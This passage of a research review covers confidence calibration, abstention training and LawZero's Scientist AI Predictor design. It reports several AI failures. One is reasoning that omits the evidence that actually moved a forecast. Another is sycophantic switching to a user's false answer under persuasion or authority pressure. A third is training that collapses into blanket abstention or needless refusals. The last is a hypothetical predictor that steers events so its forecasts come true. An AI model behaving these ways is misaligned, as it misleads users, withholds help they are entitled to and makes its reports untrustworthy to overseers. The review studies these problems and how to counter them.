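A probe at the end of the network might only pick up the answer probabilities, which the model computes there, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

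A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is still useful, because competent models are usually right when they are consistent. The result also may not extend to models that state their confidence after answering, as in RLCR, because they can check the finished answer and may notice a mistake they couldn't have predicted.

### What internal probes recover

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to forecast events. It compared the model's stated confidence with the predictions of probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether each forecast would turn out right.

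| Model and task | AUROC, probe | AUROC, comparison | ECE, probe | ECE, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B after calibration training, mathematics | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The comparison is with the model's stated confidence for forecasts and, for mathematics, with the best of several other measures, including token probability and recalibrated confidence.

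On Eternis-Forecaster's own forecasts, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Stated confidences above 50% were too high; forecasts at 93%, for example, were right 70% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is mainly a failure of self-report, not of self-knowledge. This result alone doesn't establish that, because the probe was trained on thousands of graded forecasts, and recalibrating the stated numbers on the same data might have worked as well. The result for GLM-4.5-Air is stronger evidence because its probe also ranked the forecasts better.

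The mathematics results show that some of this gap can remain after calibration training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately, and tested it on competition problems. The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure, but its lead in AUROC was 0.06, down from 0.14 in the original model. It was also slightly less well calibrated than recalibrated stated confidence. The trained model's activity therefore contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

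*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a different experiment. It suggests that the pretrained model already has the signal and that calibration training improves how the model expresses it. After training, the model expressed low confidence in most of its wrong answers. But if the signal is largely answer consistency, expressing it better would not reveal errors that the model makes consistently.

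### When the explanation doesn't match the probability

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether Eternis-Forecaster's written reasoning shows where its probabilities come from by removing one news article at a time from its prompts. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. Some of the shifts in probability could be noise, since each was based on an average of only three runs. But across all 1,303 cases, changes in the forecast correlated only weakly with changes in the reasoning (0.22).

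The model's reasoning more often mentioned the evidence that influenced its forecast when the researchers had added that evidence. When they inserted a misleading article, the forecast changed and the reasoning mentioned the article on 81% of 489 questions. The forecast followed the article without the reasoning mentioning it on only 2.5%. Someone reading the reasoning might therefore miss the influence of an ordinary source even if they would notice a planted one.

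The 32B forecaster's confidence seems to be set before it reasons. When it had to answer immediately, it stated almost the same confidence as after full reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It gave the same answer on 67% of the questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Damani and colleagues had likewise found that most of RLCR's calibration came from the reward, not from the written analysis. A plausible explanation from the model is therefore weak evidence that its stated probability is sound.

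### Why calibration transfers better than error detection

A model can become better calibrated in a new subject without getting better at recognizing its errors there. If training on other subjects has taught an overconfident model to lower every confidence it states by 30 points, its ECE in the new subject can fall sharply. But as with recalibration, its AUROC stays the same, because the ranking of its answers by confidence does not change.

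In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, most of them on factual questions.

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
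| Correctness reward | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning on confidence targets | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

On mathematics, RLCR and fine-tuning alone both improved the original model's ECE and AUROC. In other subjects, RLCR cut ECE by a third but raised AUROC by only 0.04, while fine-tuning alone almost halved ECE but lowered AUROC.

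Wang and colleagues argue that calibration rewards teach less discrimination than they could because models start with too narrow a range of confidence. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of the responses from three models had a confidence below 50%. Suppose the model states confidence value i with probability π_i, the expected calibration reward for that value is u_i, and the average over all values is J. The training push on the model's internal score for that value is

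π_i × (u_i − J)

If the model states 30% only once in a thousand answers, the push towards 30% is multiplied by 0.001, even when 30% is the correct probability. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The researchers designed the fine-tuning stage to widen this range. They sampled 50 responses to each question and set each response's confidence target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that response's own score, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target was 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. They then balanced the examples so that low confidence targets were as common as high ones. The researchers report that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, but the final scores on mathematics were clearly higher than the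 original model's, so a narrow starting range does not rule out better discrimination.

These results help to reconcile the successful transfer of RLCR and OpenForecaster with the findings of Yax and colleagues. How well trained confidence transfers depends on the measure and on the size of the distribution shift between the training questions and those in use. What the model has learned about its own accuracy may still apply after a small shift, while after a large one it may keep a general tendency to report lower confidence and some information about how consistent its answers are. Lower confidence reduces ECE wherever the model was overconfident, and consistency gives it some ability to rank answers, though it would still assign high confidence to wrong answers that it gives consistently.

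This explanation combines experiments with different models and methods. In Lee and Lee's experiments with RL-ARC, randomly reassigning the confidence scores among the answers made calibration worse both inside and outside mathematics, so the scores carried information about individual questions or answers and did not only reflect average caution. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains confidence both before and after reasoning, also improved calibration in transfer from mathematics to science and trivia questions. On SimpleQA, however, CALIBER had a higher AUROC than a simplified version of DCPO but also a higher ECE.

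A high AUROC does not prove that a model detects its errors. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which the confidence for each question equalled the chance of answering it correctly, so right and wrong answers to the same question got the same confidence. These chances were spread evenly from 0 to 1. ECE was about 0.01, and AUROC still reached 0.83 because more of the right answers came from easy questions, which had higher confidence.

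A stricter test compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this in TextWorld, a set of text-based games. Training raised AUROC within each task by 0.07 over the first three steps but did not clearly improve it over whole games. A direct test of the explanation above would make this comparison on subjects increasingly far from the training data and separately report the model's confidence in errors it repeats every time.

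### Rewording, persuasion and pressure

Confidence can also change when the conversation around a question changes. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. Most gave stable estimates when the researchers reworded the prompt or when an answer made the same point in different words. Most also gave similar confidence to answers with different meanings, as expected if the estimates mainly reflected the question. The prompt rewordings were milder than Kim and Kang's change, which replaced the original prompt with a bare question and sharply lowered token probabilities.

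Persuasion has a larger effect. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers. After one persuasive message, the ECE of stated confidence rose in eight of nine model-dataset pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, it rose from 0.22 to 0.42. Llama changed right answers to wrong ones much more often than the reverse, and its token probabilities were often higher for the new, wrong answers.

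Asking for a confidence score may make models easier to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found lower average resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset when the models had to give a score with each answer. The scores tended to fall before a model changed its answer, so they did provide some warning.

A model that adopts a user's false answer may still be able to give the right one. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) repeatedly gave models false corrections on questions that each model had already answered correctly in two wordings. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 300 of 313 questions, and Qwen 3.5 9B on 159 of 287. In a separate set of 46 conversations in which Llama had adopted a false answer, they asked it the same final question with different histories. It answered correctly 16 times with the full conversation and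 42 times when a neutral exchange replaced that conversation. The difference was not statistically reliable for the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested in the same way. The study did not measure stated confidence, but its results suggest that consistency could mislead here too, since a model might repeat the user's false answer every time.

A model that is well calibrated on ordinary inputs can still give confident answers without evidence when a prompt pressures it. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), seven models estimated a patient's pain from a transcript. Six had an expected calibration error between 0.02 and 0.07 when the text contained relevant information. But when a prompt invoked authority, some models also gave pain scores for text with no relevant information. One gave the phrase "10 inches" a pain score of 10 with 100% confidence.

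These studies tested general-purpose models such as Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o, not models trained with RLCR or similar rewards, so they do not show whether calibration training helps under pressure. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small calibration probe for each model and left the model itself unchanged. They trained the probe on persuasive conversations, and its ECE after a persuasive message stayed below 0.10 in all nine combinations. It also worked nearly as well on questions from other datasets. A model trained only on single questions does not see such conversations, so its training may need to include some in which users push back.

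## What calibrated confidence is useful for

A confidence estimate is useful when it changes how an answer is handled. Someone might check the answer, pass it to an expert or give it less weight, or the model might withhold it. These uses require different properties of the estimate, and calibration is not always the most important one.

### Choosing which outputs to review

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and a reviewer has time to check 100 answers. The model states 98% confidence in 600 answers (12 wrong), 90% in 300 (30 wrong), and 42% in 100 (58 wrong). By checking the 100 least confident answers, the reviewer catches 58 of the 100 errors. If the model had stated 90% every time, its expected calibration error would still be zero, but the reviewer would have to pick answers at random and would catch about 10 errors.

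With a fixed budget, only the ranking matters. If the model had stated 99%, 95% and 80% instead, the reviewer would still catch 58 errors. Calibration matters for deciding how large the budget should be. The reviewer can calculate from the original figures that 600 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.10 = 42 errors remain after the 100 checks. The same calculation with the inflated figures would give only 21.

Real models can come close to the constant case. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) tested a language model on predictions from tables of patient data. Without examples in the prompt, the model's stated confidence averaged 0.856, but its accuracy was 49%. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not help find errors. With examples, its confidence averaged between 0.93 and 0.95 for both easy and hard patients. On the same 300 patients, XGBoost, a conventional classifier, was right 99% of the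 time when its confidence was above 85%, and 73% of the time otherwise.

### Passing a case to a person or a stronger model

A system that can refer cases has to compare the cost of a likely error with the cost of a referral. Suppose an error costs L, a referral costs r, the model has probability p of being right, and the expert has probability s. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and referring has an expected cost of r + (1 − s)L. The system should therefore refer the case when

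p < s − r / L

If an error costs £100, a referral costs £5, and the expert is right 95% of the time, a model should refer any case where its chance of being right is below 90%. This use requires calibration, because a model that states 92% when its true chance is 80% will keep the case, at an expected cost of £20 instead of the £10 for referring it.

Here, s has to be the expert's accuracy on the referred cases, which are often the hard ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) let participants replace a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with their own. Their replacements were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so referring uncertain cases to them would probably not have helped.

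### Weighting votes among sampled answers

A developer can sample several answers to a question and use the most common one. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence can refine the choice. Suppose three samples give answer A with confidences of 30%, 35% and 40%, and two give answer B with confidences of 75% and 80%. A wins a plain vote, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.55 to 1.05.

When independent voters choose between two options, the best weight for each vote is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. A vote at 90% has a weight of 2.20 and a vote at 60% only 0.41, so one vote at 90% outweighs five at 60%. Samples from one model are not independent, and no weighting will correct an error that the model repeats confidently in every sample. If the confidence is the same for every sample, the weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted one. Damani and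 colleagues nevertheless report that weighting votes by the confidence of models trained with RLCR improved accuracy.

Training for correctness can make even plain voting among a model's sampled answers less effective. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *TruthRL* that voting among more samples made Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, more accurate, less often wrong and more willing to abstain. After supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for correctness, the model almost never abstained, and voting reduced its errors much less.

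### Training models to abstain

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The table also includes R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" on questions that it got wrong in all 256 attempts. The figures are averages over four sets of factual questions.

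| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| | Correctness reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| | Correctness reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
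| | R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 45% |
| | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

Compared with the correctness reward, TruthRL reduced the share of right answers by 10 percentage points for Qwen and 8 for Llama, but it reduced the share of wrong answers by 58 and 29 points. The models abstained selectively. If the correctness-trained Qwen had declined as many questions as the TruthRL version did, but at random, it would have got only about 9% of all questions right, half the TruthRL version's rate.

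Error rate alone is not enough to compare models, since a model that declines every question has an error rate of zero. With Qwen, R-Tuning gave wrong answers to fewer questions than TruthRL (11.3% against 12.9%), but it also gave only about half as many right answers. It would score higher than TruthRL only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 5.5 times the credit for a right one, and with a penalty that large, both models would do better to decline every question.

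Some questions are unanswerable because they leave out necessary information or contain a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that even leading models struggled to abstain on such questions, and that reinforcement learning with correctness rewards made them worse at it. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, therefore trained a 3B Qwen model on questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. On the unanswerable questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

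| Version | Right, answerable | Declined, answerable | Declined, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the original model. Compared with the same training without unanswerable questions, it reduced right and wrong answers on answerable questions by about 10 points each. If a wrong answer is penalized as much as a right answer is rewarded, the two versions therefore score almost the same on answerable questions, and Abstain-R1 is far better on unanswerable ones.

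The reward trains the model to recognise missing information more than the limits of its own ability. Even when the model cannot solve a problem, it earns more reward by guessing than by abstaining, unless it puts the probability that the problem is unanswerable above 50%.

Rewards for abstention can also lead a model to always abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback, such as abstaining. When c was 0.4 in a maze task, standard reinforcement learning methods led the system to take the fallback every time. Early in training, attempts usually fail, so the fallback earns more on average. As the system falls back more often, it makes fewer attempts, and the training signal that could reverse this shrinks towards zero.

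Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln(1 − P(error))

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model to try. Suppose an attempt at a question succeeds with probability p. If p is above c, both the ordinary reward and GracefulRL favour always attempting the question. If p is below c, the ordinary reward favours never attempting it, while GracefulRL favours attempting it just often enough to keep the chance of an error at 1 − c.

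Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with instructions that ranged from "always attempt an answer" (c = 0) to "avoid guessing" (c = 0.8). On AIME competition problems, moving from the first instruction to the last reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, but also reduced right answers by 3.1 percentage points. Since the model can have solved at most 20.9% of the problems at c = 0, it lost at least one in seven of its right answers. Across the range of caution, their method, GracefulRL, produced more right answers and fewer errors than a model trained with RLCR that abstained below a confidence threshold. When the only decision is whether to answer, training that decision directly may work better than training a confidence estimate first.

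In Minesweeper, an agent trained only to win solved 67.4% of the puzzles and hit a mine in 17.0%. A more cautious agent, trained with GracefulRL and a reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing, solved 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. An agent trained with a standard method and the same reward never hit a mine, but it never solved a puzzle either. Arora and colleagues also mention handing a task to another model as a possible fallback, but they do not test it.

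### Whether models act on their own confidence

An agent that searches, makes purchases or edits files has to act on its uncertainty as well as report it. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) measured seven models' confidence on ordinary questions, then tested whether the models' actions matched that confidence.

In a betting test, models stated or otherwise revealed a probability for a future event, then saw the market's probability and placed a bet. A model that gives the event a 70% probability should bet on it when the market's probability is 50%. Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and some strong models bet against that side more often than not. Six of the seven models chose the right side every time when betting on a fair coin, so most could do the calculation. The models might reasonably have moved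 their estimates towards the market's, but that should only have made their bets smaller, without changing which side they bet on.

In another test, the models could call a search tool and were told that its answers would be reliably correct. They used it somewhat more when their confidence was low, but for some models confidence and tool use were almost unrelated. When a user told the models they were wrong, they gave up some answers they had been confident in and defended others they had doubted.

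Better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, though this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only seven models. Pal and colleagues also note that their measures of confidence may not capture what the models act on. Asking three open models for a percentage at the end of their first answer made their reactions to a challenge match their answer consistency more closely, but barely changed how well those reactions matched token probability.

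Telling a model the penalty for an error does not solve the problem either, as Kalai and colleagues had found. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a wrong answer would lose between 0.1 and 100 points. The models hardly ever abstained, even at the highest penalties. The researchers then decided when each model should abstain by applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten models still scored below zero, because their stated confidence was also too high.

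There is good evidence that models sometimes use their confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the alternatives they tested, such as features of the question's wording. Altering Gemma 3 27B's internal activity to raise its confidence made it abstain less, and lowering its confidence made it abstain more. Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly found that stated confidence is better at predicting whether a model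 will commit to an answer than whether the answer is right.

These results are compatible if models have a rough internal threshold but don't adjust it to the stakes. Kumaran and colleagues encouraged abstention in one prompt and gave an explicit confidence threshold in another, whereas Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. If software applies the threshold, the model doesn't have to work it out, but the software still needs good confidence estimates.

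Tools can make those estimates worse. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a 3B Qwen model with and without tools on questions it got wrong either way. On HotpotQA, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.86 without tools and 0.97 after training to use web search. On a set of mathematics problems, its average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.89 after training to run code. The researchers suggest the results differ because failed code produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. An agent that should ask for help may therefore become more confident after a poor search. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked through longer tasks.

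Calibration rewards made Xuan and colleagues' search agents better calibrated, but the effect on accuracy depended on the reward. For a 7B model on factual questions outside its training data, RLCR's reward cut ECE from 0.44 to 0.05 but lowered accuracy from 40.7% to 24.4%. A reward that gave every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0 cut ECE to 0.15 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 40.9%. The experiments covered only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

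### How people read hedges and percentages

When a person makes the final decision, a model's confidence is useful only if that person interprets it well. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to each read 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The participants did not see the model's token probabilities.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' usual explanations. Their estimates of the models' accuracy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing, while the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so participants may have overestimated partly because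 they expected a more typical set of questions.

In the second experiment, 179 participants read explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The wording strongly affected their confidence. Longer explanations also raised it, but did not help them recognise errors (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the hedge). Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability. In this subset, participants were better calibrated and better at recognising errors. This simulates a model that hedges appropriately, but no participant used such a model throughout.

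Percentages are more precise than phrases, but people may not use them well. Kapoor and colleagues showed users a model's numerical confidence and warned against drawing firm conclusions from the results. Participants learned after each question whether the model had been right, so they could judge its reliability without the numbers. Users outside an experiment often don't get that feedback, so the numbers might matter more to them.

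### Training for the listener

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models on how a listener would react to their answers. One model wrote ten responses to each trivia question, and another played the listener, deciding whether to accept each one. The researchers removed the answer itself from each response, so the listener had to judge by the tone and details. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one ranked highest, followed by rejecting a right answer and then accepting a wrong one. The researchers turned these rankings into about 14,000 training pairs for direct preference optimization.

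With a simulated listener, the training raised AUROC by an average of 20.7 points across three models. In a test on 100 questions, human annotators accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and did not reject significantly more correct ones. The trained models hedged more when they were likely to be wrong and wrote with more detail and authority when they were likely to be right. The added detail and authority could make the remaining confident errors more persuasive.

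*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to whole paragraphs. A model writes a passage that includes statements of confidence, and a simulated reader uses the passage to forecast the answers to related questions. The model's reward depends on how well those forecasts score under a proper scoring rule. This method avoids grading every sentence, and it rewards a hedge only if the hedge improves the reader's forecasts. Llama 2 7B trained this way was about as accurate as versions trained for factual accuracy, and better calibrated.

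### Constant hedging and overreliance

A common objection to training models to express doubt is that they will hedge everything, which would be as uninformative as constant confidence. In the review example, a model that hedged only its 100 least confident answers would flag 58 errors and 42 right answers. One that hedged all 1,000 would flag every error along with 900 right answers, and readers would soon ignore the hedges. Abstain-R1's results show that training can produce this kind of excess when it does not penalise needless refusals. The remedy is to penalise unnecessary doubt as well as unjustified confidence, as LACIE does.

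Good calibration can also lead people to trust a model too much. A person who has seen answers given with 98% confidence turn out right for months may stop checking them. Even with perfect calibration, 10,000 such answers would include about 200 errors, and the model's past record is little evidence of how it will do on a new kind of question. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite evidence that confident errors do lasting damage to users' trust, but there seems to be no direct experiment on whether a good calibration record leads to overtrust.

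A reviewer can guard against this by using some of the checks on randomly chosen confident answers. In the review example, moving 10 of the 100 checks to the 98% group would lower the expected number of errors caught from 58 to about 52. Over ten batches, the reviewer would check 100 answers from that group, finding about 2 errors if the group was still 98% right and about 10 if its accuracy had fallen to 90%.

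## Training on text marked with its source

Developers can't use calibration rewards on many of the claims people most want judged, such as what a company intends or whether a policy would work, because there are no known answers to score against. They have only what various people have written about those claims. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, proposes to train a model called the Scientist AI Predictor on this writing, with each claim marked as something a particular source wrote. The model would then estimate whether the claims are true. LawZero says the marking is meant to distinguish "A wrote X" from "X is true".

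Two earlier papers led to this design. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues studied how to limit the risk of an action when several theories of the world fit the evidence. Their approach checks what the more cautious of the plausible theories predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) then proposed the Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. It is the most developed attempt to base safety on probabilistic training, but it consists of requirements, arguments and proofs, without experiments.

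### Predicting text and estimating truth

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains source-marking with an example in which someone floods the internet with pages stating that the Earth is flat. A model trained to predict text will give "flat" a higher probability after "The Earth is", because the word now appears there more often. If each page instead enters the training data as "this website stated that the Earth is flat", more copies teach the model more about the people who run such websites. The model has to work out the Earth's shape separately, from all the evidence.

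The Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". An ordinary language model instead gives the probability that those words come next in a text.

LawZero cares about this difference mainly for safety. People write to persuade, flatter or protect themselves, and Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that a model that imitates their text also reproduces the goals behind it. Training on human approval can then add sycophancy. A model trained only to estimate what is true could predict what a liar will write without learning to lie to its users.

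### One claim from record to answer

Suppose Anna Reed writes on her website in May 2026: "Velorin tea lowers blood pressure." (Reed, the tea and the numbers below are fictional.)

The first stage, which LawZero calls contextualization, turns the sentence into the record "Anna Reed wrote on her website in May 2026: 'Velorin tea lowers blood pressure.'" This record is true even if the tea doesn't lower blood pressure. LawZero enters everything in the data as a communication act, with its author, place and date, except for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements, which it enters as plain facts.

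The claim "Velorin tea lowers blood pressure" becomes a hidden variable, meaning that it is either true or false but nobody has directly observed which. Whenever the system explains a record that makes a claim, it has to take into account whether the claim is true. Without this requirement, it could learn to predict what tea sellers write without estimating whether the tea works.

A second model, the Explainer, then proposes other hidden statements that could account for the record, such as "Reed earns money from selling Velorin tea". The Explainer only makes suggestions, and the Predictor judges how likely they are. Suppose that before seeing Reed's sentence, the Predictor gives a 20% probability to the tea working and, independently, 70% to Reed selling it. It also estimates how likely Reed would be to write the sentence in each case:

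| | Tea works | Tea does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Reed sells the tea | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reed does not sell it | 0.30 | 0.05 |

If the tea works, the probability of the record is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.72. If not, it is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(tea works | record) = 0.2 × 0.72 / (0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.575) = 0.144 / 0.604 ≈ 0.24

Reed's sentence raises the estimate only from 20% to 24%, because someone selling the tea would probably write it whether or not the tea works. If the Predictor knew that Reed had nothing to sell, the same sentence would raise the estimate to 60%. If Reed's motives remained unknown but the data also included a trial whose results were four times as likely if the tea works as if it doesn't, the estimate would be 56%.

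No computer could do this calculation over every hidden statement that might matter, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. The Predictor can answer directly or average over hidden statements from the Explainer. After reading the record, it should give a 95% probability that Reed sells the tea. The tea has a 22% chance of working if she sells it and a 60% chance if she does not, so the average is 0.95 × 0.22 + 0.05 × 0.60, which is again about 0.24. Training penalizes the Predictor when probabilities that should fit together in this way do not.

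Finally, the answer must pass a guardrail before the user sees it. The program code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the user sees "24%" and if the user gets no answer. The designers choose the harm, which here could be that a patient stops taking prescribed medicine and has a stroke. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. If the chance of a stroke is 0.10% without the answer and 0.11% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.1, so the user gets the answer under a threshold of 0.5.

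In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a 55% probability, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing that figure would cause harm, so the user receives only the word "noprediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.7, above the threshold of 0.5.

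### Whether current models' probabilities fit together

The tea calculation gave the same answer by two routes. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven frontier models achieve this without LawZero's training. In one task, the models read conflicting news reports about whether a textile plant would close, along with each source's past accuracy. In separate conversations, they estimated the probability of closure, the probability that a particular source was careful, and the probability of closure in each of two cases, if that source was careful and if it was careless.

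GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent models. Their direct answers differed from the answers implied by their other estimates by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, with an average gap of 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine percentage points for probabilities near 50%. For Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a substantial part of the inconsistency remained when Potash reworded the questions, so asking again would not remove it.

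Large gaps were a useful sign of error. Depending on the model, answers with a gap above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the correct probability as answers with a gap of at most 0.1. But consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was 0.08, but its direct answers were still 0.34 away from the correct log-odds. Some of that error came from questions that described probabilities only in words such as "usually", which a model can reasonably interpret in different ways.

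The indirect route was closer to the correct probability than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so an Explainer would not automatically improve the answers of today's models. LawZero's training might change that, but Potash's results show that it would have to make the direct and indirect estimates more accurate as well as make them agree.

### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

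A published forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank. If developers kept whichever version of a model had the most accurate published forecasts, they could select one that makes its own forecasts come true. Consequence-invariant training prevents this by ensuring that the effects of releasing a prediction never influence which model the training produces, whether through rewards, parameter updates or the choice between saved versions. The dataset stays fixed during the training run. Developers may add events observed after deployment to a later model's dataset, but only as ordinary records.

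The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. The scaffold can include a query about what would happen if a particular number were released, and training can reward an accurate answer without favouring one outcome over another. Training on past events can also meet the requirement if the model's forecasts could not have affected the outcomes, but training on live events would not meet it if the forecasts were public and could influence those events.

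Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically, using symmetry. Suppose that relabelling possible futures, such as by exchanging left and right in a symmetrical world, leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Training that does not favour any outcome should then treat a Predictor and its relabelled copy in the same way.

In their example, a number z goes up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast sets the chance that it goes up, within limits of 25% and 75%. A Predictor with no preference between up and down would give forecasts at 3 and −3 that add up to 100%. A Predictor that steers z towards 5 fails this test because it forecasts 75% whenever z is below 5, including at both 3 and −3. But a Predictor that steers z towards 0 passes, since it forecasts 25% at 3 and 75% at −3. The symmetry therefore doesn't protect against a goal that looks the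 same after the relabelling.

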